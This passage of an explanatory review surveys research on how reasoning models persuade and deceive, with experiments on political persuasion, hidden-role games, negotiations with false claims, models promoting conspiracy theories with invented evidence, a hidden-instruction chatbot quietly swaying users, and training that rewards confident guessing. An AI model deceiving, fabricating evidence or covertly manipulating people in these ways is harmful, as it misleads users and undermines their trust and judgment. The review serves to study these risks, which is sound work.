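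This is the most direct evidence so far about human readers, but it has obvious gaps. The raters judged which post was more persuasive, and nobody measured whether they had changed their minds. A short post leaves little room for planning or for answering objections, which is where thinking might help most. The GPT-4o in the test was the latest version, with extra training on what users prefer, so the two models differed in more than reasoning. The o1 was a version without safety training, because the released one refused to write the posts. The test also dates from 2024, which is old for this field. Still, a method that greatly improved results in programming left short political posts about as persuasive as before, so gains on checkable tasks do not automatically carry over to persuasion.

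*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) tried to train the social skill directly, using games in which players hide their roles and try to expose each other. The training rewarded models for winning, and the results were erratic. Gains were clearest in the "institution" family of games. In elimination games, models sometimes learned useful habits of accusing and voting that did not improve their overall play. Part of the difficulty is that a game involves many messages and several other players but ends in a single win or loss, which gives little indication of which messages mattered. A mathematics problem also gives one score at the end, but that score doesn't depend on how anyone else reacts.

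Directly rewarding social outcomes works so unreliably that it would be surprising if practice at algebra produced large social gains. But the training may have failed because the reward signal was weak, and a model that already reasons well might make better use of the same signal.

*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) found that the best reasoning models of the time struggled to work out who was on which side in *Avalon*, a game of hidden loyalties. A much smaller model without reasoning training did better when separate software kept track of the probabilities. The smaller system played only the good side, so it had to detect deception but never had to deceive.

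### Thinking switched on and off

Some models let users turn thinking on or off, so the same parameters can produce replies with or without it. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this feature in an experiment where models tried to persuade other models. The experiment paired seven models with one another, some of them in both modes. On factual questions, the persuader argued for a wrong answer after the listener had given the correct one. On matters of opinion, the persuader tried to move the listener between support, neutrality and opposition. The persuasion rate is the share of attempts after which the listener adopted the persuader's answer.

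When the listener could also read the persuader's thinking content, the rate rose from 46.3 to 65.8 per cent. However, the results when the researchers replaced the thinking content with other text weaken this as evidence for the power of reasoning.

| What the listener received with the argument | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 46.3% |
| The persuader's thinking content | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
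| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's thinking on the same question | 32.4% |

Most of the benefit of showing the thinking seems to come from its length. Random tokens (text fragments in no order) added 15.3 percentage points, compared with 19.5 for real thinking content, and repeating the conclusion did better than any reasoning. Content still mattered, since thinking borrowed from another model, which often did not match the argument, lowered the rate to well below the baseline.

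The comparison with hidden thinking matters more for human users, because hidden thinking affects only the reply. The results were mixed. On factual questions, switching thinking on lowered the persuasion rate by 8.7 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.4 points for Qwen3-32B, but raised it by 1.7 points for Hunyuan-7B. Zhao and colleagues suggest that thinking sometimes introduced contradictions into the argument. That is plausible here, because a persuader that works out the right answer still has to argue for a wrong one. A propagandist promoting a false story would face the same problem, but one presenting a true, one-sided case would not.

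The researchers also ranked the models by their mathematics scores. Listeners that were weaker at mathematics were persuaded more often, but persuaders that were stronger at it did not succeed noticeably more often. Thinking helped most with resisting persuasion. Listeners with thinking switched on were 3.4 percentage points less likely to abandon a correct answer when the persuader's thinking was hidden, and 10.4 points less likely when it was visible.

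### Why model listeners are poor substitutes for people

A person who received a page of random characters would assume something had broken, so the padding result applies to language models and not to people. Other differences between people and language models as listeners are harder to spot.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, measured them with old discussions from ChangeMyView, where people mark the replies that have changed their view. They formed 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, one successful and one not, and had eight models judge each reply while playing the part of the person who wrote the post. To score the agreement they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

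$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of judgements on which model and human agreed, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Half of the replies had succeeded, so p_e is 0.5. The best model, GPT-5.5, agreed with the human 58.9 per cent of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.589 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.178, where 1 is perfect agreement. The worst model's kappa was 0.079. The models agreed with one another much more than with people. They gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. They also preferred replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas people responded better to new material.

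Length is an exception, because longer replies succeeded more often with both people and models. So some of the length effect that Zhao and colleagues found may also apply to people, if the extra text is meaningful. That would fit the finding that chatbots persuade people by making many claims.

Models also have their own weaknesses as listeners. In Kim and Khashabi's *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models more often abandoned their answer to a multiple-choice question when the user's objection included detailed reasoning, even if that reasoning led to a wrong answer. But they also gave way readily to casual objections with little or no justification. A model that drops a correct answer because someone asks if it is sure is a poor test of how persuasive an argument is.

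The way researchers build a simulated listener can affect the success rate more than the persuader's method does. In *A Thousand Faces* (2026), a strategic method of persuasion succeeded with 37.4 per cent of simulated listeners, compared with 19.5 per cent for a direct appeal, which gives some support to the idea that planning helps. The same method succeeded 89 to 100 per cent of the time on three older benchmarks, so the absolute success rates are a poor guide to how often it would work on a person.

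### Persuading without understanding the listener

A skilled human persuader asks questions, works out what the other person cares about and chooses arguments to match. This relies on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to understand behaviour in terms of what someone knows, believes and wants. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025, could use theory of mind to plan.

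In the game, a persuader tries to get a listener to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, and the listener is missing four. Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, and the listener, who likes safety, speed and public trust, starts out preferring C. Telling the listener that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety is enough to persuade them to choose A. If the persuader also mentions that B would increase speed and public trust, the listener chooses B. To win, the persuader has to share the right facts and withhold others.

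In half of the games, the persuader could see what the listener knew and wanted. In the rest, the persuader had to ask for this information or infer it. There were three kinds of listener: a bot that strictly followed its assigned preferences and revealed nothing unless asked, a person playing a role with assigned preferences, and a person with their own preferences. The figures show how often the listener chose the persuader's proposal.

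| Listener | o3, hidden | Human persuaders, hidden | o3, visible | Human persuaders, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| Person in an assigned role | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| Person with own preferences | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Against the bot, o3 was excellent when it could see the listener's state of mind and no better than chance when it could not. It took a losing approach for this game, asking fewer questions than people did (4.7 versus 6.1 per game) and revealing about twice as many facts (5.3 versus 2.5). Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 showed no evidence of planning with a model of the listener's mind, though they note other possible causes, such as difficulty tracking several steps or dealing with an unusually unhelpful partner.

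The weakness hardly mattered with human listeners. When the listener's preferences were hidden, o3 did at least as well as the human persuaders, and when they were visible it did clearly better. Yet in the role-play games with hidden preferences, it asked only 0.4 questions per game and shared 4.4 facts. The researchers calculated that the same conversations would have persuaded the bot in only 2 per cent of those games.

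This is partly because people are more cooperative than the bot. They say what they want to know without being asked, and may go along with the persuader's choice when they lose nothing by it. In the role-play games they almost never made a worse choice than the bot would have made with the same information, and in 19 per cent of cases they made a better one. Much of o3's success therefore did not come from tricking people into bad decisions.

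The experiments with people were small. Moore and colleagues kept 184 of 413 role-play games and 146 of 422 games with real preferences. They excluded the rest mostly because the listener's first choice did not match their stated or assigned preferences. The 94 per cent figure comes from 18 games. In the last experiment, o3's gain from seeing the listener's preferences was no longer statistically significant when the researchers relaxed the exclusion rule, but o3 still outperformed human persuaders in games where the preferences were visible.

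The study casts doubt on the most sophisticated way reasoning might help. o3, a strong reasoning model, persuaded people mainly by supplying a lot of information, much like the chatbots in the larger political experiments. It was very good at using facts about the listener once it had them, which suggests that reasoning might add more when a campaign already holds data on its targets. The small benefit of personal data in the political experiments is some evidence against this, although that data revealed less about what each person wanted from the policy. But the study's three experiments all used o3 and none included a version without thinking, so they don't show how much its reasoning contributed.

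### Deception in games and negotiations

Deception includes lying, hiding information, and speaking in a way that invites a false belief, according to *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Researchers often study all three in games such as *Among Us*, in which impostors try to avoid exposure while the other players discuss whom to vote out.

*Lies We Can See* (2026) summarises earlier findings from text versions of the game. Stronger models deceived more effectively because they were more persuasive in discussion, and impostors relied more on vague answers than on outright lies. Vague answers leave a deceiver with less of a story to keep consistent. The paper warns that these experiments used fixed prompts and fixed software for memory and planning. The results may therefore reflect the set-up as much as the model.

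*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) directly compares reasoning and non-reasoning models in a simulated market, where they competed for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and deadlines. GPT-4o played the client and saw only what the bidders said. Another copy of GPT-4o saw the private profiles and counted false claims. The reasoning models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, and the non-reasoning models were Kimi-K2, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2.

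Even when the instructions did not mention deception, every model made at least one false claim in at least 84 per cent of single-round bids. Ying and colleagues' data do not support their conclusion that reasoning models build denser lies, and only weakly support their conclusion that these models do not win more. In longer negotiations where the rules allowed deception, pairs of reasoning models made 4.1 to 4.4 false claims per session, and pairs of non-reasoning models made 3.9 to 4.3. In single-round bids, the reasoning models made slightly fewer false claims on average. The evidence on winning is weak because six of the seven pairings in the longer negotiations were between models of the same group, which cannot show whether reasoning models beat non-reasoning ones.

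The longer negotiations let bidders question each other's earlier statements, so they come closest to testing whether a bidder can keep a false story consistent. But the published measures count false claims and wins rather than contradictions, so they don't show whether bidders managed this.

Experience made a clearer difference than the type of model. In a further experiment, each model reviewed one past session, wrote down a lesson and revised its own instructions. Where deception was allowed, Qwen's win rate rose from 12 to 56 per cent, and it made false claims more often. GPT-5 reached 46 per cent. Neither model was retrained. Qwen is classed as a non-reasoning model, but reviewing a failure and drawing a lesson from it is a kind of reasoning, so the distinction between the two groups may be less sharp than the labels suggest.

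More recent models differ widely in how often they deceive. In *Four Bridges* (2026), one player knows which room is deadly and can warn the others, lure them into it or stay silent. GPT-5.6 Terra deceived the others in 6 per cent of its games, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in every game. The two Claude models mostly proposed the deadly room to another player, and Grok mostly withheld what it knew. A model's developer did not reliably predict how often it deceived, since rates ranged from 59 to 100 per cent among Claude models and from 6 to 90 per cent among GPT models.

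These rates measure how often the models deceive in a game that rewards deceit, not how well they would deceive a person. They are evidence against the view that deception simply rises with ability. Whatever training gave GPT-5.6 Terra its low rate appears to matter a great deal.

### The experiment that would settle it

No published experiment seems to have compared people's attitudes after conversations with the same model with thinking switched on and switched off. It would be easy to build from existing methods. Researchers would assign participants at random to one of four versions of a chatbot:

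| | Replies of any length | Replies matched for length and number of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | A | C |
| Thinking on but hidden | B | D |

All four versions would use the same model and the same instructions. Thinking takes time, so the software would have to delay the faster versions' replies. Otherwise, participants might respond to the difference in waiting time. B minus A gives the total benefit of thinking, and D minus C gives the part that does not depend on saying more. If B is more persuasive than A but C and D are equally persuasive, thinking works by producing more claims. If D is more persuasive than C, thinking helps the model choose or present its arguments better.

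The number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where δ is the smallest difference worth finding and σ is the spread of people's final ratings after adjusting for their starting opinion. The two constants set a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. If σ is 20 points, finding a difference of 2 pp takes about 1,570 people per group, and finding 1 pp takes about 6,270. Testing whether B's lead over A differs from D's lead over C by the same amount would take twice as many. These are large numbers, but the political persuasion experiments of 2025 were larger.

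Some additions would cover the remaining mechanisms. Researchers could have the model argue for a false factual claim in half of the conversations, instruct some participants to question it closely, and count its contradictions. Varying the number of turns would show whether planning helps over a longer conversation. Hiding the participant's priorities from the model in some conversations and revealing them in others would repeat the theory-of-mind test with a proper comparison.

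Comparing a model's replies with thinking on and off may miss part of the effect of reasoning training, which changes the model's parameters and so may alter its replies even with thinking off. Testing the warning that researchers attach to their training methods would therefore also require comparing two copies of an open-weight model whose post-training differed only in whether it included reasoning training. If the copy with reasoning training were no more persuasive with thinking on or off, the case for the warning would have to rest on other uses of reasoning, such as planning a whole campaign.

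## False claims made on request and by mistake

In most of the political experiments, models argued for policies on which reasonable people disagree. Someone who spreads misinformation needs a model to argue for something false, which may be harder because true claims usually have more evidence behind them and people tend to find strong arguments more convincing. But a listener can rarely check evidence during a conversation, and a persuader who is free to invent it can offer whatever sounds most convincing.

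*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. On average, most of the models tested were about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at refuting them.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75, so that every rating had room to rise or fall. They then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory. The conversation typically took five to ten minutes, and afterwards the participant rated the theory again.

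The first experiment, with 1,092 people, used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained so that it almost never refused. It raised belief by 13.7 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The second experiment, with 814 people, used the standard GPT-4o, which raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant in either experiment. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, because the standard model promoted the theories just as readily.

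None of the experiments had a control group, so part of each change could have come from just thinking about the theory. If that alone had raised belief by 0.8 points, the true effect in each direction in the first experiment would have been 12.9 points. Small differences between the two directions therefore mean little, but the gap of about 25 points between the two groups is not in doubt.

Arguing against a theory did produce more large changes of mind. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8 per cent of those who heard the case for it. The scale may explain part of this difference, because the average participant started at about 55 and could fall by 55 points but rise by only 45.

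Participants did not seem to notice when a model was misleading them. They rated the model that promoted the theory about as unbiased as the model that refuted it, and rated its arguments stronger (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8). Their trust in AI also rose slightly more with the model that promoted the theory. They had chosen theories they already half believed, so they may have liked hearing that they were right.

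### Newer models, corrections and shared posts

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people talked to one of four newer models, each with its developer's normal safeguards. The instructions explicitly allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to argue for the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it did so | Supporting claims that were false | Change in belief |
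|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

When they argued against the theory, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3, so again neither direction had a consistent advantage. More false claims did not go with more persuasion either, since Claude made the fewest of the three and raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the earlier finding that Llama was no more persuasive when Hackenburg and colleagues told it to make things up.

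These effects are larger than GPT-4o's, but the comparison cannot show whether better reasoning made any difference. The newer models also wrote about twice as many words per conversation, and their participants were about ten years younger on average than those who had talked to the standard GPT-4o.

GPT-5.2 mostly did not promote the theories, although the researchers had told it to convince people of them. It refused outright in 15.6 per cent of conversations and argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent. People who talked to it ended up believing the theory less. A highly capable model can therefore resist this kind of request, but the results for the other three models show that ordinary safeguards do not ensure that a model will.

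Every participant who had heard the case for a theory received a correction before leaving. They first read that the model might have used false information. Then a new instance of GPT-4o went through the earlier conversation with them and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 17.7 points, to below where it had started. In the fourth, people who had heard the case against their theory also had a corrective conversation, and their new doubts remained. The corrections therefore seem to do more than reverse the effect of the earlier conversation. However, a real propagandist would not correct false claims right after making them, and these experiments did not test whether a correction would still work weeks later.

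The results for social-media posts were more encouraging. Participants in the fourth experiment wrote a post about their theory before and after the conversation, and each time rated how likely they would be to share it. Among those who heard the case against the theory, the proportion who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2. Hearing the case for the theory had much less effect. The proportion who would post in support rose by 8.8 percentage points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4 with Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

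The difference was just as large among people whose private belief had not moved towards the model's side. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. But the posts were imaginary, and a false belief can do harm even if nobody posts about it. For example, a parent who comes to believe that a safe vaccine is deadly may not have their child vaccinated.

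### An instruction to be accurate

The third experiment, with 818 people, tested a simple safeguard. The researchers no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. With these instructions, GPT-4o was no less effective at refuting conspiracy theories but much worse at promoting them.

The model did not promote the theory in 14.8 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to. In these, it often began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. Where it did promote the theory, its effect was 64 per cent of the standard model's effect without the rule. These figures imply an average rise in belief of roughly 4 points, compared with 11.9 in the second experiment.

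Some of the effect survived because a model can mislead people with true statements, which is called paltering. To argue that a vaccine is deadly, for example, a model could list real side effects, a real factory recall and a real lawsuit, and leave out the millions of people who took the vaccine safely. In all three experiments with GPT-4o, most of what the model said in support of the theories was accurate. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, where a fact-checker testing each claim separately would find little wrong, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third.

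### Steering people towards right and wrong answers

Conspiracy beliefs are hard to mark as right or wrong, especially since a few of the theories are true. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, mostly used questions with definite answers. In their first study, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned more for answering correctly. A fifth of them worked alone. The rest chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant who earned a bonus for successful persuasion. For each question, the software randomly chose whether the persuader should steer the quiz taker towards the right or the wrong answer. A second study replaced Claude with DeepSeek v3 and had no human persuaders.

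| Persuader | Correct answers without a persuader | When steered towards the right answer | When steered towards the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Claude was better than the paid humans at both tasks, and its deception lowered quiz takers' accuracy by more than its honest advice raised it. But people working alone already got 70.2 per cent right, so an honest persuader could add at most 29.8 percentage points, while a deceptive one could take away up to 70.2. Claude achieved 41 per cent of the possible gain and 22 per cent of the possible loss, and DeepSeek achieved 34 and 23 per cent. By this measure, honest persuasion was more effective than deception, probably because it is hard to argue people out of answers they already know.

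DeepSeek was better than the humans at misleading people, but it was not clearly more persuasive overall. This comparison is loose because the humans came from the first study and only some of the questions were the same.

The models became less persuasive as the quiz went on. On the first question, people followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than the humans' advice. This lead shrank by about one point per question, to about 4 by the tenth. DeepSeek's smaller lead had disappeared by then. The decline came mainly from questions on which the models argued for the wrong answer. When people had remained at least 80 per cent confident in a right answer that Claude had argued against, they followed its later advice 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made no difference to how often people followed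 that person's later advice.

People can therefore learn to distrust a model that misleads them, but this quiz made that unusually easy because half of the advice was wrong and quiz takers often knew enough to notice. A chatbot that misleads people on one subject and gives good advice on nearly everything else would be much harder to catch.

Claude's confident wording may also have made it more persuasive. It used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more often than the humans did, and in an exploratory analysis this accounted for part of its advantage. A confident tone would be just as persuasive when the model makes a false claim by mistake.

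### Why training can reward confident guesses

A model can mislead people without anyone asking it to, by presenting a false or unsupported statement as fact. Researchers call this a hallucination. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can encourage hallucinations because, in its simplest form, it gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".

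Suppose that the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, that a wrong answer costs c, and that admitting ignorance earns a. Guessing is then worth p − c(1 − p) on average, which is more than a whenever

$$p>\frac{a+c}{1+c}$$

Suppose a test gives a language model one point for a right answer and none for saying it doesn't know. If a wrong answer also scores zero, guessing raises the model's expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses one point, the model should answer only when it is more likely right than wrong, and if it loses three, only when it is more than 75 per cent sure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that admitting ignorance is never the best choice under right-or-wrong scoring, and finds that most popular tests of language models score answers this way.

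GRPO, the training algorithm that scores each attempt relative to the others, creates the same incentive to guess. In the planet problem, where one of four attempts was correct, admitting ignorance would have scored −0.58, the same as a wrong answer, while a lucky guess would have scored +1.73.

Training seems to have the predicted effect. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested models on mathematics problems that lacked the information needed to answer them. Standard reinforcement training reduced the rate at which models declined to answer, in some cases by 80 per cent or more. When one training problem in ten was unanswerable, the models largely went back to declining such problems and lost little accuracy on ordinary ones.

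Changing the reward can help too. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a moderate reward for saying "I don't know". This reduced wrong answers without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Another option is to have the model state its confidence and reward it when that confidence matches how often it is right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) warns that rewarding only this match may improve it but make the model's answers less accurate, and sets out conditions for rewards that encourage both.

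Besides guessing, a model can make false claims because its reasoning leads it to misstate facts it knows. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) located the false step in models' reasoning and, where the error was factual, asked the same model about that fact separately. In nearly 70 per cent of the hallucinated samples, the model then answered correctly. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a model answers correctly with thinking off and incorrectly with it on. Rewarding only the final answer does little to prevent these errors, since it does not check the individual steps.

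### Whether reasoning models still make more errors

In 2025 there was good reason to suspect that reasoning models were less reliable about facts. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more* reported that o3 hallucinated 33 per cent of the time in OpenAI's testing, twice as often as o1. o3 made more claims overall, so it made both more true claims and more false ones. That November, the testing company Artificial Analysis released a set of difficult factual questions on more than 40 topics. Its *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three of the models tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

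Reasoning models can differ greatly in how often they make false claims by mistake. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of them on a test of short factual questions. o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and declined to answer 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined to answer 52 per cent. o4-mini made more errors because it guessed where gpt-5-thinking-mini usually declined to answer.

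By December 2026 the best models did much better. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gives each model a net score that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 67. It answered 79 per cent of all the questions correctly, which implies that it gave wrong answers to about 12 per cent. The test also measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not give a right one:

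$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}$$

When Claude, the most knowledgeable model, could not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 57 per cent of the time (12 / 21). Two versions of Gemini 4 had the lowest rate, 4 per cent, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8 per cent. A model can therefore have a low rate without knowing a lot, as long as it declines to guess.

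OpenAI's own tests also show improvement. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 in conversations that users had flagged for mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer still, with the clearest gains at low reasoning settings. But two Stanford researchers told Fortune, in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), that the system card does not always explain its evaluations properly.

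The pattern of 2025 is therefore not a general rule. *HalluHard* (2026), a test that uses multi-turn conversations, found that more capable models hallucinated less and that reasoning models did better than others. But giving a reasoning model more time to think did not consistently help, because it then tended to write longer answers with more claims that could be wrong.

Researchers still disagree about how the training itself affects hallucination. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites one study in which reinforcement learning reduced hallucinations if the model had first learned from worked examples, and another in which it often increased them anyway. Most such comparisons change several things at once. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched 58 sources for a case where changing one thing alone made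 a model better at reasoning but less reliable about facts. They found none, so the question remains open. The experiment with unanswerable problems comes close, but it concerns missing information in mathematics rather than facts about the world.

A model with good factual knowledge can still make false claims when told to. Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score on the 2025 version of the Artificial Analysis test, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. When Costello and colleagues told the same model to promote conspiracy theories, 89 per cent of its supporting claims were false.

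### Debunking and the balance between truth and falsehood

The same abilities can help people correct falsehoods. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), a model used evidence to answer each conspiracy believer's own reasons. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still lower two months later, although only about a quarter of the participants stopped believing their theory. The result challenged psychologists' long-held doubt that facts could change the minds of committed believers, which rested on the assumption that such people want to believe. The reduction seems to have lasted better than the changes in political views that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, but the studies differed too much to compare directly.

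The approach also works on deep-rooted beliefs. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, tested it on 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. In another experiment, with nearly 1,000 people, it worked whether participants thought they were talking to a person or to a model, according to ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. That makes it more likely that the content of the messages persuaded people. The 2024 study's researchers suggest building such tools into search engines, MIT Sloan reports, so that people who look up a conspiracy theory also find accurate information about it.

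Models can check facts on a scale that people cannot. Costello and colleagues used a model with web access to rate 95,707 claims from their first three experiments. Claims refuting conspiracy theories needed checking as well as claims promoting them. When the version of GPT-4o without safeguards refuted the theories, about 12 per cent of its claims were false, compared with 27 per cent when it promoted them.

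An accuracy rule therefore helps, because it weakens the case for a false theory without weakening the case against it. Quick corrections would also help, as would repeated use of the same model, provided that people can find out when it has misled them. More trust in AI would not help by itself, because across the four experiments, people who trusted AI more shifted their views further in whichever direction the model argued.

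The rule was weak mainly because it was only a line in the model's instructions. Whoever runs a chatbot writes those instructions, and an operator who wants to deceive people can delete the line or replace it with permission to invent evidence. Training a model to resist, as GPT-5.2 did, is a stronger safeguard because the operator cannot remove it by editing a prompt. But it protects people only from that model, and an operator can switch to one that complies.

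## Influence outside the laboratory

An operator whose chatbot will argue for anything still needs people to listen to it. Outside an experiment, a campaign's impact depends on how many people it reaches and how many of them pay attention, as well as on how persuasive it is:

$$\text{impact}=N\times e\times s$$

Here N is the number of people the campaign reaches, e is the share of them who engage with its message, and s is the average shift in opinion among those who do. Laboratory experiments measure s and keep e close to 1 by paying people to take part. If a new model doubled s but only half as many people stayed to talk to it, the campaign's total effect would not change.

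### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A company could try to influence its users much less obviously. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how well that would work.

Researchers built their own chatbot, with web search, a voice mode and other features of commercial products, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in three US states. Only 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand, although the researchers paid participants.

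After these people had used the chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment that everyone receives without conditions. It was to do this only where the conversation offered a natural opening, at most once per conversation, and in one or two sentences. Another 1,106 people used the chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary version, but during the final survey they had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

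| | Quiet persuasion over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Average shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a yes-or-no vote on $1,500 a month | 1 pp (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 pp (16.9 to 24.9) |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and the brackets give 95 per cent intervals. For the last row, the researchers treated a survey question about a monthly payment as if it were a ballot proposal. The single conversation had about ten times the effect of the eight weeks. The interval for the quiet method runs from zero to about twice the estimate, so the method may have had no effect.

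One reason for the small effect is that the chatbot rarely had occasion to bring up basic income. Velez and colleagues had picked the topic because it bears on jobs, money and AI, and they expected nearly everyone in the group to hear about it. After five weeks, only a third had. They then put an economic news story in every user's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the figure to 60 per cent by the end. Even so, basic income came up in only 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

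The formula shows how these numbers combine. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points, and the estimated shift among those people was 0.068 standard deviations. For every 1,000 users, that gives

$$1{,}000\times0.51\times0.068\approx35$$

standard deviations of opinion change in total, or 0.035 each. (This had to match the measured 0.034, apart from rounding, because the researchers obtained 0.068 by dividing the overall effect by 0.51.) In the open conversation everybody engaged, so the total for 1,000 people would be 1,000 × 1 × 0.36 = 360.

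The rarity of openings explains only part of the gap, since people who did hear the argument moved by 0.068, compared with 0.36 after the open conversation. They also heard less of it. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing matters too, because people answered the survey straight after the open conversation but might have heard the quiet arguments weeks before. In the political experiments of 2025, about 36 per cent of a conversation's effect remained after a month. The same decay would reduce 0.36 to 0.13, which is still almost four times the quiet effect.

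Users in the quiet-persuasion group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and to feel that it was trying to persuade them. They were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they did not use it less during the study. A company that tried harder to persuade users might therefore increase s but reduce e.

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have a meaningful effect, but that depends on how many users would put up with it. Open conversations do as well as the quiet method if about 9 per cent of users (0.034 / 0.36) have one, and far fewer might. Some campaigns in the US midterm elections of November 2026 had chatbots text voters. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign that got replies from 1.7 per cent of the people it targeted. If everyone who replied had moved by 0.36, the average shift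 among everyone texted would have been 0.006. However, a campaign can text millions of people who have never used its chatbot, so its N can be larger.

Waiting for users to raise politics would not help much either. According to an Anthropic analysis that Velez and colleagues cite, elections or voting came up in 0.51 per cent of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterms. In about 0.01 per cent, users asked for a voting recommendation.

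The study could overstate or understate how persuasive chatbots are in other settings. It covered a single issue on which few Americans have firm opinions, and it paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week, so the effects might be even smaller in a heated election or in ordinary use. But the chatbot could mention basic income only once per session, the researchers had not trained it to persuade, and participants knew they might encounter persuasive material, so a less restrained operator might produce larger effects.

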